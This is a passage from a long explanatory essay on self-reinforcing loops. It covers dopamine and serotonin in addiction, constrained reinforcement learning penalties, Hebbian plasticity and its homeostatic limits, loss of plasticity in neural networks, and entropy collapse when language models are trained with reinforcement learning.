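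The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* compares dopamine and serotonin to the pedals of a car. An ordinary reward lowers serotonin as it arrives, which releases the brake, so serotonin can't do much to stop a loop that the reward drives. A drug that raises serotonin along with dopamine should keep the brake on.

Cocaine raises both dopamine and serotonin, because it prevents cells from taking either chemical back up. In 2021 Yue Li and colleagues used mice with an altered serotonin transporter that cocaine could not block. More of these mice than normal mice kept taking cocaine despite shocks. Raising serotonin had the opposite effect in mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons. Pascoli and colleagues think this explains why fewer mice persist with cocaine than with direct dopamine stimulation. About 23 percent persisted in their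 cocaine experiment, compared with 30 to 50 percent in Yang's groups before treatment. *The neurochemical substrates of habitual and goal-directed control* describes other rodent experiments in which lowering serotonin in the forebrain increased compulsive cocaine seeking, and a drug that raises serotonin reversed the increase.

In people, serotonin doesn't look like the simple opposite of dopamine. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 107 placebo-controlled studies of healthy volunteers. Raising dopamine improved learning from rewards. Raising serotonin improved learning from punishments but did not reduce learning from rewards. Raising either chemical also made people more willing to put up with drawbacks such as waiting for a larger reward. The effects were modest, and many of the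 studies had weaknesses in how they assigned participants to treatments.

Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013), in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, gave 90 volunteers a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that raises serotonin, or a placebo. In one part of the task, people won money by not pressing a button, which is difficult because the prospect of a reward makes people want to act. People on the placebo held back correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent on the dopamine drug and 43 percent on the serotonin drug, although the evidence for the serotonin drug's effect was weaker. If dopamine simply promoted action and serotonin simply inhibited it, the dopamine drug should have made people worse at holding back and the serotonin drug should have made them better.

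Robert Malenka, who led the mouse study, told The Transmitter that he did not believe his team had found a general principle of how dopamine and serotonin work. Serotonin probably restrains reward seeking in some brain areas and situations. In people, it may do more to help them learn from harm.

### A brain disease or a bad choice?

Zheng and colleagues call addiction a chronic, relapsing brain disorder, and many addiction researchers agree. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* describes how repeated drug use changes circuits for reward, stress and control, and argues that these changes drive the shift from voluntary use to compulsive seeking. In this view, a person who keeps using a drug despite disastrous consequences has partly lost the ability to stop.

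Heyman accepts that drugs change the brain and that addiction harms people, but denies that addicts' drug use is compulsive. People who quit often say that they wanted to be better parents or to stop embarrassing their families, or that they had money or legal troubles. Heyman argues that such considerations influence ordinary decisions but don't cure diseases like Alzheimer's or diabetes.

On the choice view, people can choose something that makes their lives worse because, Heyman argues, they compare today's options rather than whole ways of living. Suppose a day with a drug is worth 10 to someone and a day without it is worth 8, and that constant use gradually lowers both by 6. A constant user then gets 4 from a day with the drug and only 2 from the first day without it. The drug looks better on any given day, but someone who never uses it gets 8 a day and a constant user gets 4. If a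 new job adds 3 to every day without the drug, the constant user's first day without it is worth 5, so stopping becomes the better choice even for today.

In 2013 Heyman wrote that no published study had shown that brain changes from drugs cause compulsive use. The 2018 mouse experiment partly answers this objection. Strengthening one set of connections was enough to make mice persist despite shocks, although they were working for dopamine stimulation and not a drug. The choice view also doesn't easily explain why eight of Pascoli's 35 mice carried on when the others stopped. The mice were closely related genetically, had the same history with cocaine and faced the same shocks, so the others can't have stopped because they had better alternatives.

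But a change in the brain need not be permanent or remove all control. The mice that stopped no longer showed the strengthening that cocaine had produced, and even those that persisted pressed less for a while when the shocks began. Programs that pay people for drug-free urine samples also reduce drug use while the payments last, which suggests that addicted people can respond to incentives at least somewhat. Heyman's survey evidence can't settle how much they respond. People with more education, higher incomes and fewer psychiatric problems quit more often, but they may have had milder addictions as well as better alternatives.

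The choice view fits most users better, because most stop and their circumstances help predict who will. The disease view is more useful for explaining why a minority keep using drugs when others in the same circumstances stop.

### A penalty that rises with the harm

As in Redish's simulations, a good enough alternative can draw most reinforcement learning agents away from any one action. Designers can also easily add punishment by subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder, because an agent will keep causing the harm if it gains more than the penalty subtracts.

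In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty. The agent maximizes its reward minus λ times the harm, where λ is the penalty weight. After each round of training, a common rule changes the weight as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C* − *d*))

Here *C* is the average harm in that round, *d* is the limit, and η is the step size. The weight rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it.

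Suppose a delivery robot gains 1 point each time it takes a shortcut, which causes an average of 0.2 collisions per trip. The limit is 0.05 collisions per trip, and η is 10. The robot takes the shortcut on every trip in a round if the shortcut's net value, 1 − 0.2λ, is above zero.

| Round | Penalty weight λ | Net value of the shortcut | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
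| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Rounds 5 to 8 then repeat. The robot uses the shortcut in one round out of four, so collisions average exactly 0.05 per trip over each cycle. But the collision rate is four times the limit in that round, and it was above the limit throughout the first four rounds. Engineers can reduce these swings by changing the policy more gradually. The rule still responds only after harm has occurred, so it is better suited to minor harms, such as scratched paint, than to serious ones, such as injured pedestrians.

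The method has worked well in tests. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Borong Zhang and colleagues used it to train robot-control models that follow instructions in simulated homes. The models' total score for safety violations was about 84 percent lower than with the best earlier method, and they succeeded at their tasks at least as often. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, had already applied the method to a language model, using one learned model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to test prompts fell from 53 percent to about 2 percent. Neither result shows how the method performs in a system that keeps learning after release, which would have more time to find harms that the scoring model misses.

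Constrained learning resembles punishment in that harm makes an action less likely, but it isn't a close match for what stopped the mice. The algorithm gives each unit of harm more and more weight while total harm is above a limit, and none of the mouse experiments shows that each shock counted for more as shocks accumulated.

Adding more objectives gives only limited protection when one reward has no upper limit. If the robot also earns up to 10 points for safety, it can lose at most 10 points by being careless, so it will take any shortcut worth more than that. Four more goals worth 10 points each would raise the most it could lose to 50, but the delivery reward could still exceed this. The designer could make each further delivery worth less, as with the parcels in the homeostatic example, or set a limit on collisions that applies no matter how many deliveries the robot makes.

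A rising penalty can overtake any fixed reward, but this may take a long time. If the shortcut were worth 20 points instead of 1, λ would have to reach 100, and the robot would exceed the collision limit for 67 rounds first. If the shortcut's value instead rose by 1 point every round, the penalty would never catch up, because it grows by only 0.3 points a round. Some programs also cap λ to keep training stable, and a large enough reward can then outweigh the penalty permanently.

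## How connections between neurons are kept from growing without limit

Punishment and better alternatives weaken a self-reinforcing loop by changing what an animal or robot does. Another such loop operates at synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another. Like the repetition that builds habits, this loop needs no reward.

### Cells that fire together

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them strengthens. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning and widely regard it as a basis of long-term memory. As the connection strengthens, the first neuron sets off the second more easily, so the two fire together more often and the connection strengthens again.

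Suppose a neuron has one input, fixed at 1, and its output is the input multiplied by the weight, or strength, of the connection. At each step, Hebb's rule increases the weight by the product of the learning rate, the input and the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 10 percent per step, and after 100 steps it is about 13,800 times as large.

The computer scientist Erkki Oja added a correction in 1982:

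Δ*w* = η(*xy* − *y*²*w*)

where *x* is the input, *y* the output, *w* the weight and η the learning rate. In this example the output equals the weight, so each change is 0.1 × (*w* − *w*³). That is positive when the weight is below 1, negative when it is above 1, and zero at exactly 1.

| Step | Weight under Hebb's rule | Weight with Oja's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
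| 20 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,378 | 1.00 |

Zenke and Gerstner (2017) explain in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* that the correction in Oja's rule always catches up with growth because it depends on the square of the neuron's output. The correction also weakens every connection onto the neuron, including silent ones. With several inputs, the squares of the weights come to sum to 1. This limits total growth but still lets one connection crowd out the rest. If only one of two inputs stays active, its weight goes to 1 and the other's falls to 0.

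### Scaling, thresholds and inhibition

Real neurons have a slower limit called synaptic scaling. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues took neurons from the visual cortex of rodents, grew them in a dish and treated them with drugs for two days. According to *How voltage-gated calcium channels gate forms of homeostatic synaptic plasticity*, drugs that silenced the neurons or blocked the signals between them made the synapses stronger, and a drug that raised activity by blocking inhibition made them weaker. This negative feedback pushes activity back toward a preferred level. Zenke and Gerstner give the example of neurons that normally fire five times a second and return to that rate within about a day of a disturbance.

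Scaling can change all of a neuron's synapses by roughly the same factor. In *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors*, silencing mouse neurons for two days raised their average synaptic current from 19.7 to 28.0 picoamperes, a 42 percent increase that applied to weak and strong synapses alike. Conversely, *Differential Scaling of Synaptic Molecules within Functional Zones of an Excitatory Synapse* found that two days of raised activity reduced the amount of a receptor at rat synapses by about 10 percent.

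Scaling all of a neuron's connections by the same factor matters because the neuron's memory lies largely in which connections are stronger than others. Suppose four connections have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 2, and the neuron needs to halve its total input. Halving each weight gives 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the first is still twice as strong as the second. Subtracting 2 from each gives the same total, but the weights become 6, 2, 0 and 0, and the neuron no longer responds to two of its inputs.

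Neurons do not always follow this rule. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* reports that when researchers silenced part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, in living animals, the synapses that strengthened did not all do so by the same factor. Scaling may therefore distort some memories while steadying activity.

It is also unclear whether scaling responds to how much a neuron fires. *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* compared a drug that stopped firing with one that blocked incoming signals but reduced firing only moderately. The synapses strengthened by similar amounts, 47 and 43 percent, which suggests the neurons were responding to lost input.

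The second limit is a sliding threshold, which Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed in 1982 to explain how neurons in the visual cortex become selective. In their theory, an active connection strengthens if the receiving neuron fires above a threshold rate and weakens if it fires below that rate. A common version sets the threshold at the square of the neuron's recent average firing rate, divided by a target rate. With a target of 5, an average rate of 5 gives a threshold of 5. If the average rises to 10, the threshold rises to 20, so firing at 10 weakens the connections that caused it. Researchers still disagree about whether real neurons have such a threshold.

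Inhibition can also grow with activity. Active neurons excite inhibitory neurons, which in turn reduce their firing, and inhibitory synapses can themselves change strength. In cultures of mouse neurons, *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* found that inhibitory synapses changed strength with the neurons' firing, unlike the excitatory synapses in the earlier experiment. Inhibition may therefore be the better candidate for a limit that depends on how active a neuron is.

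### The timing problem

Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli point out in *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity* (2017) that the best-documented of these limits seem too slow to prevent runaway growth. Experimenters can trigger Hebbian strengthening in seconds to minutes, but synaptic scaling takes hours or days. If each step in the earlier example lasted a second, the weight would grow 13,800-fold in under two minutes, and a correction the next day would be too late.

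A slightly late correction makes activity swing up and down, as when someone keeps overcorrecting a shower that responds slowly. With a longer delay, the correction never regains control. Zenke and colleagues simulated 25,000 connected neurons with a learning rule based on measurements from brain tissue. Firing ran out of control within 10 to 20 seconds, whether they used a sliding threshold that averaged activity over three minutes or scaling that took an hour. Earlier simulations in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner, 2013) had shown that a limit must detect changes in firing within seconds to minutes.

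The exact figure depends on the simulated network. Zenke and Gerstner think published estimates could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10 but probably not by 100. A day is 1,440 minutes, so errors of this size are unlikely to explain the gap.

One possible explanation is that synapses change more slowly in a living brain than in the tissue slices where they were measured. This is plausible for parts of the cortex that adapt over days, but less so for the hippocampus, which has to store events that happen only once. Zenke and colleagues therefore conclude that brains probably also have faster-acting limits that most models leave out.

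Simply speeding up a known limit would cause a different problem. Zenke and Gerstner simulated a neuron with 40 inputs that sometimes became very active and 400 that stayed quiet. With a threshold that adjusted over an hour, all the connections grew to their maximum. Adjusting the threshold over 10 seconds kept firing under control, but the active inputs, which the neuron should have learned to pick out, ended up with weaker connections than the quiet ones.

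A limit that acts only outside a permitted range would avoid this. One fast process could weaken connections when firing is very high, and another could strengthen them when it is very low, leaving firing free to vary in between. In simulations by Zenke and Gerstner, such a neuron could settle at either a high or a low level of firing and so keep a memory without constant recall. Capping each synapse would not be enough, because even if each could grow by only 50 percent, all of them might do so at once.

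Heterosynaptic plasticity is the leading candidate for what sets the upper limit. In this process, strong activity changes synapses that did not take part in it. Bursts of firing can quickly weaken a neuron's strong synapses, and when one cluster of synapses grows, its neighbors may shrink. Adding heterosynaptic plasticity to simulated networks has prevented runaway growth. The process resembles Oja's correction, but it also strengthens some weak synapses, and researchers do not know how well it preserves the ratios between weights.

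Dopamine might help by permitting lasting changes only at certain moments, which would slow Hebbian learning enough for slower limits to keep up. Fast changes in inhibition might also help. *Stability and learning in excitatory synapses by nonlinear inhibitory plasticity* presents a 2022 model in which inhibitory synapses adjust according to the receiving neuron's firing rate and so restrain the excitatory ones. But Zenke and Gerstner note that the inhibitory adjustments seen in experiments appear relatively slow. The models show which mechanisms would work if they were fast enough, but they don't show which ones brains use.

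### Does sleep weaken synapses?

Much of this slow scaling might happen during sleep. In 2003 Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed that learning during the day strengthens synapses overall and that sleep weakens them again. In 2017 their group measured thousands of synapses in the cortex of mice and found that the area of contact was about 18 percent smaller after sleep than after time awake. The largest synapses hardly changed, which might protect strong memories but means that the synapses were not all scaled by a common factor.

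Results from Turrigiano's laboratory fit less well with the idea that sleep weakens synapses throughout the brain every night. In 2016 the laboratory found that after closing one eye lowered firing rates in the visual cortex of young rats, the rates recovered while the rats were awake and not while they slept. In 2021 it found that firing rates that had become too high came down during sleep and not while the rats were awake. Another of its studies that year found that synaptic strength in young rats' visual cortex was stable across sleep and waking. Sleep may therefore help to reduce excessive activity without this widespread nightly weakening.

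### Weight decay and normalization

Most artificial networks do not learn by Hebb's rule. They adjust their weights to reduce an error, and the adjustments usually shrink as the error does. Their weights can still grow over long training, so engineers commonly use weight decay, which moves every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give the usual form for language models:

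*w* ← *w* − γλ*w*

Here γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. A default value for λ has become 0.1. With λ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes 0.01 percent of a weight, so a weight that training did not otherwise change would halve in about 6,900 steps.

Like synaptic scaling, weight decay multiplies many weights by the same factor, which preserves their ratios. Unlike scaling, it doesn't depend on activity. If an artificial unit goes silent, decay keeps shrinking its weights, whereas scaling would strengthen a silent neuron's synapses until it fired again.

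Normalization responds to activity. In its most common form in language models, it rescales the signals in a layer to a standard spread each time the network processes a piece of text. This is more like fast inhibition than synaptic scaling, because it changes the signals immediately without changing the weights. The weights can therefore keep growing with no visible effect on the layer's output. If the weights feeding a normalized layer all double, its output stays the same, but the network learns more slowly, because an update of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1 percent and a weight of 2 by only half a percent.

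### Networks that stop learning

A network can keep its signals under control and still lose its plasticity, the ability to learn something new. This differs from forgetting, in which new learning damages old skills. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated loss of plasticity by giving one network a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the network trained on 1,200 images to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair.

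On early tasks, the networks got up to 88 percent of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, or worse. An earlier version of the study, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported that accuracy fell from 89 to 77 percent.

The same problem occurred in reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm also used to train language models. Even when its surroundings never changed, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million, it failed every attempt. Most of the units in the robot's neural network had gone dormant, meaning they were almost never active.

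Continual backpropagation, the remedy that worked best, occasionally replaces the least useful units. It scores each unit by how strong its output has recently been and how large its outgoing weights are. Each new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm then protects it from replacement for a set number of updates, because it would otherwise score lowest. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

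This kept the networks learning through at least 5,000 picture tasks, and the robot kept improving through 50 million steps. In a third test, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, five at a time. With ordinary training, it ended up 5 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Replacing units removed the deficit.

Penalizing large weights also helped in many cases, but it made the robot's weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking. Some popular methods, including normalization, made the loss of plasticity worse.

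Replacing units resembles upward synaptic scaling in that both bring inactive parts of a network back into use. But scaling strengthens a neuron's existing connections, while replacement discards what the unit had learned.

### Do larger models lose plasticity?

Language models are much larger than these networks, and size seems to delay the problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on eight languages in rotation. They trained on each language for 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) before switching to the next. After every full rotation, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese.

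Learning other languages at first helped the larger models with Vietnamese, but all the models eventually began to learn it less efficiently, despite a weight decay of 0.1. The smallest got worse after the first rotation and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. On the fitted curve, doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by only about 1.8. The decline would start at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models tested, and the measured effects were small, typically a few percent or less. The three smallest models tested on a constant mixture of languages also declined, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

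In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in an existing model with a billion parameters. After both versions were further trained to follow instructions, one first trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several standard tests than one first trained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the curve, but Springer and colleagues attribute the drop largely to greater forgetting. Longer training had made the model's existing abilities easier to damage, which is different from making new ones harder to learn.

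*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to the last layer of language models, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. During training, error signals pass through this layer to reach the rest of the network. After long training on medical abstracts, the layer passed on weaker signals from mathematics, programming and general questions, and the model learned those subjects more slowly, though it learned from further medical abstracts as well as it had before. Restoring the last layer to its original state recovered part of the lost ability.

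Ren and colleagues suggest that this could become a self-reinforcing loop, which is one possible way for the loss to grow. If less of the signal from a new subject gets through, the last layer has to do more of the adapting, which may shape it further around the subjects it already handles. Their experiments give stronger evidence for the weakened signal than for the loop.

Han and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then trained each on new tasks. The best results came from decay values of 0.3 to 1.0, above the usual 0.1. In one case, a model with stronger decay was worse at predicting text after its first round of training but better at the new tasks afterwards. Selecting a model by its score after the first round could therefore favor one that learns less well later.

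Starting again from random weights restores plasticity but erases everything the model has learned. In a small language model, *FIRE* (2026) found that this did more harm than good, while a gentler method of resetting the weights kept performance high. Researchers still don't agree on why networks lose plasticity. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that remedies aimed at different symptoms all prevent the same change, in which the error becomes nearly flat in most directions, leaving little information about how to adjust the weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured weight growth, dormant units and two faults in how models attend to text, and none of these tracked the decline in every model.

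### Able to learn, whatever the lesson

None of these methods distinguishes good behavior from bad. Suppose the two-action learner that gets 2 for A and 1 for B also loses 1 percent of θ at every step. The probability of A then stops rising between 96 and 97 percent, where the decay of θ cancels the increase from reward. The learner still tries B occasionally, so decay limits crowding out here. But the probability would level off at the same point if A were harmful and the reward failed to reflect it.

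In a large network, no single weight sets the probability of an action, so small weights don't guarantee varied behavior. A language model can keep its full ability to learn and still end up giving only a few different answers. Plasticity lets a continual learner pick up a harmful habit that earns reward, and also drop it once the reward is corrected.

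## Language models that narrow during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model less varied: the model solves more problems, but its answers become more alike.

### From sampled answers to a changed model

A language model writes by drawing each token at random according to a set of probabilities, which are its policy. To train a model on mathematics or programming, engineers often sample several answers to the same problem and have a program score each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. The changed model generates the next round of answers.

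Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 40 percent of the time and with a diagram 10 percent of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50 percent. In a group of eight answers, algebra appears 3.2 times on average and the diagram 0.8 times, so algebra gets four times as much reinforcement, even though both methods always give the right answer. The diagram does not appear in 43 percent of groups.

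The table shows the average result of three updates for a simplified learner with a step size of 1 and one adjustable preference for each row of outcomes.

| Updates | Algebra | Diagram | Wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 59% | 11% | 30% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 0.58 |

The model uses the diagram slightly more often at first, as wrong answers become rarer, but then uses it less as algebra becomes more common, even though the diagram never failed. In the two-action example, either action could take over by chance, but here the method that starts out more likely has an advantage.

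The last column is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum is over the options, and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely options, 0.33 for a 90:10 split, and 0 when one option is certain. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives an effective number of options, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.4 for the 90:10 split. In the table, this effective number falls from 2.6 to 1.8.

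For language models, researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens in an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose average fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The average reflects variety in wording as well as in method, so it only indirectly measures how many approaches a model still tries.

Reward does not always narrow a policy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, showed that, for the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy after an update is approximately

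−η × Cov(ln *p*, *A*)

where η is the step size and *A*, the advantage, is how much better than expected an answer scored. The covariance is positive when likely answers tend to score better than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. Rewarding a rare answer raises entropy. In Cui and colleagues' experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, and it was larger on easy problems, where the model's favorite answers were usually right.

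### Accuracy in exchange for entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without any measure to keep entropy up. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance. The first 800 steps, a third of training, accounted for more than 90 percent of both.

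They found that a simple curve fitted the results:

*R* = −*a e*^*H* + *b*

Here *R* is the score on test problems, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 60. The score is about 42 at an entropy of 0.6 and about 49 at 0.1, and it reaches its maximum of 50 when entropy is zero. A model at 0.1 can therefore gain only about one more point, however long training continues.

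When fitted to only the first 36 steps of training, the curve predicted the scores of one family of models 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for one model, which suggests that *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data.

A good fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement or the plateau. Entropy and performance both change quickly early in training and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that researchers using other models or training data have seen different patterns.

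A better test is to hold entropy steady and see whether the model still improves. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They added a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended higher than in a model trained without the extra reward. A model can therefore improve without a lasting drop in entropy. This is compatible with Cui's curve, which describes only training without such measures, but it means the ceiling is not a fixed property of the model.

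In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models by rewarding their answers at random. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, entropy fell under the usual training rule and rose when they removed one part of it, called clipping, but accuracy could improve in either case. Another model's accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no fixed causal relationship between entropy and performance. Their results also contradict the claim in *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer screens, that this kind of training can't raise entropy without an explicit bonus.

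### When narrowing helps

Some narrowing is part of learning, since a model should stop using methods it has learned don't work. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that early gains came from falling entropy in wrong answers, while later gains depended more on reinforcing tokens the model was still uncertain about.

Whether further narrowing helps depends on which answers the model already gives most often. Suppose it answers one problem correctly 60 percent of the time and another 30 percent of the time, and gives the same wrong answer whenever it misses a given problem. If it narrows completely to its most frequent answers, it will always solve the first problem and never the second, raising its average accuracy from 45 to 50 percent. But before narrowing, it had a 94 percent chance of solving the second problem at least once in eight attempts. Afterward, it never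 produces the right answer, so it can no longer be rewarded for it.

Chen and colleagues similarly found that, with random rewards and clipping, stronger models improved steadily on hard competition problems, while a weaker model's performance fluctuated without improving. They suggest that narrowing helps a strong model on easy problems because most of its answers are already correct, but can make a weaker model keep repeating its mistakes.

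In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy was almost unrelated to average accuracy on three of the mathematics tests, but higher entropy was associated with a better chance of solving a problem on those tests at least once in 64 attempts. Narrowing also made the models overconfident. After training, they gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two shrank, so a model's confidence was a less reliable sign of whether it was correct.

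*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, diagnoses collapse only if entropy keeps falling after the reward stops rising. The collapsed agents still produced long sequences of searches, but the searches were nearly identical.

### A model that improved and then collapsed

A plateau wastes computing time, but further training can also make a model worse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems with REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, and a reward of 1 for code that passed every test. The share of correct programs rose from 25 to 81 percent in about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The problems came from the same pool throughout, so a change of task can't explain the decline.

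Lin's explanation is that training first sharpened useful skills and then narrowed the model around brittle patterns that had happened to earn reward. But Lin did not measure entropy, and narrowing alone would not make the model fail. In the algebra example, correct answers became more common with every update. A fall to zero requires another cause, such as updates for some problems damaging weights that the model needs for others.

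The 200-step result also comes from a single run with noisy measurements. Each point was the share of 16 programs that passed for one randomly chosen problem, so a peak or crash could reflect how easy or hard that problem was. The same noise affects a follow-up test, in which Lin resumed training for 20 steps from the models saved at steps 50 and 150. The two runs had similar average scores over those 20 steps, 27 and 24 percent, though Lin presents their final scores of 81 percent and zero as a stark contrast.

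The main experiments used ten successive campaigns of 20 steps. In plain training, each campaign started from the model that the previous one had produced. Lin compared several remedies:

- Early stopping saved the best version from each campaign and started the next one from it. It also set the next campaign's length to three steps more than the previous one had needed to reach its peak, within limits of 8 and 20 steps.
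- CARE, a system that Lin designed, acted only between campaigns. It used a record of past results to decide which version to keep and whether to shorten the next campaign.
- GRPO replaced REINFORCE as the rule for updating the model.

| Training of the 7B model | Runs | Average final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 5 | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% |
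| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% | 0–28.1% |

Each method had three to five runs, so the intervals are wide and all of them overlap. Early stopping and GRPO appeared to do better than plain training, but the results don't show which of the two is better. Combining them improved on GRPO alone in two of three runs. The third run was at about 33 percent after nine campaigns and fell to zero in the tenth. With a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, the order was different: CARE reached 9.5 percent, early stopping 8.2, GRPO 6.8 and plain training 4.9.

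None of the 7B model's averages beats the 25 percent it scored before any training, so the remedies seem to have limited the damage more than they produced lasting improvement. Even that is uncertain, because the model's scores depended heavily on which test problems were used. After five campaigns of plain training, it scored 12.3 percent on one set and 41.5 percent on another, while an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7 and 34.2 percent. Lin warns against comparing the two sets directly, but the difference in difficulty can't explain why the smaller model did so much worse than the larger one on the first set and better on the second.

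GRPO did not prevent declines within a campaign. The final score averaged 16.5 percentage points below the peak, compared with 17.6 points under REINFORCE. Noise probably accounts for part of both gaps, since the best of 20 fluctuating scores will usually be higher than the last one even if the model hasn't changed. Lin does not estimate the gap that noise alone would produce. GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE came from keeping more of its progress from one campaign to the next.

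Another test, with three campaigns of 50 steps, added a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Lin classes this as a constraint on the model's parameters, although it penalizes changes in the model's outputs. The three campaigns ended at 6, 75 and 22 percent without a penalty, at 7, 10 and 8 percent with a fixed penalty, and at 0, 6 and 0 percent with a penalty that grew from one campaign to the next. Lin argues that the penalty tied the model to the damaged version left by the previous campaign. That can't explain the penalized models' results of 7 and 0 percent in the first campaign, when no damaged version existed. Lin does not report how many runs these figures come from.

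### Paying for variety

An entropy bonus adds α*H* to the reward, where α sets how strongly variety is rewarded. If training reaches the best policy for this combined objective, each answer has a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/α), where *r* is its reward. Answers with equal rewards become equally likely, whatever their starting probabilities, so the diagram would become as likely as algebra.

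The bonus is hard to use with language models because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a problem has two correct answers and 10,000 wrong ones. With α at 0.05, the best policy is almost always correct. At 0.1 it is correct 81 percent of the time, and at 0.2 only 3 percent, because spreading probability over thousands of wrong answers gains more from the bonus than it loses in reward.

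Real models are similarly sensitive to the bonus weight. Cui and colleagues found that a weight of 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy rise sharply. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple bonus often produced incoherent text.

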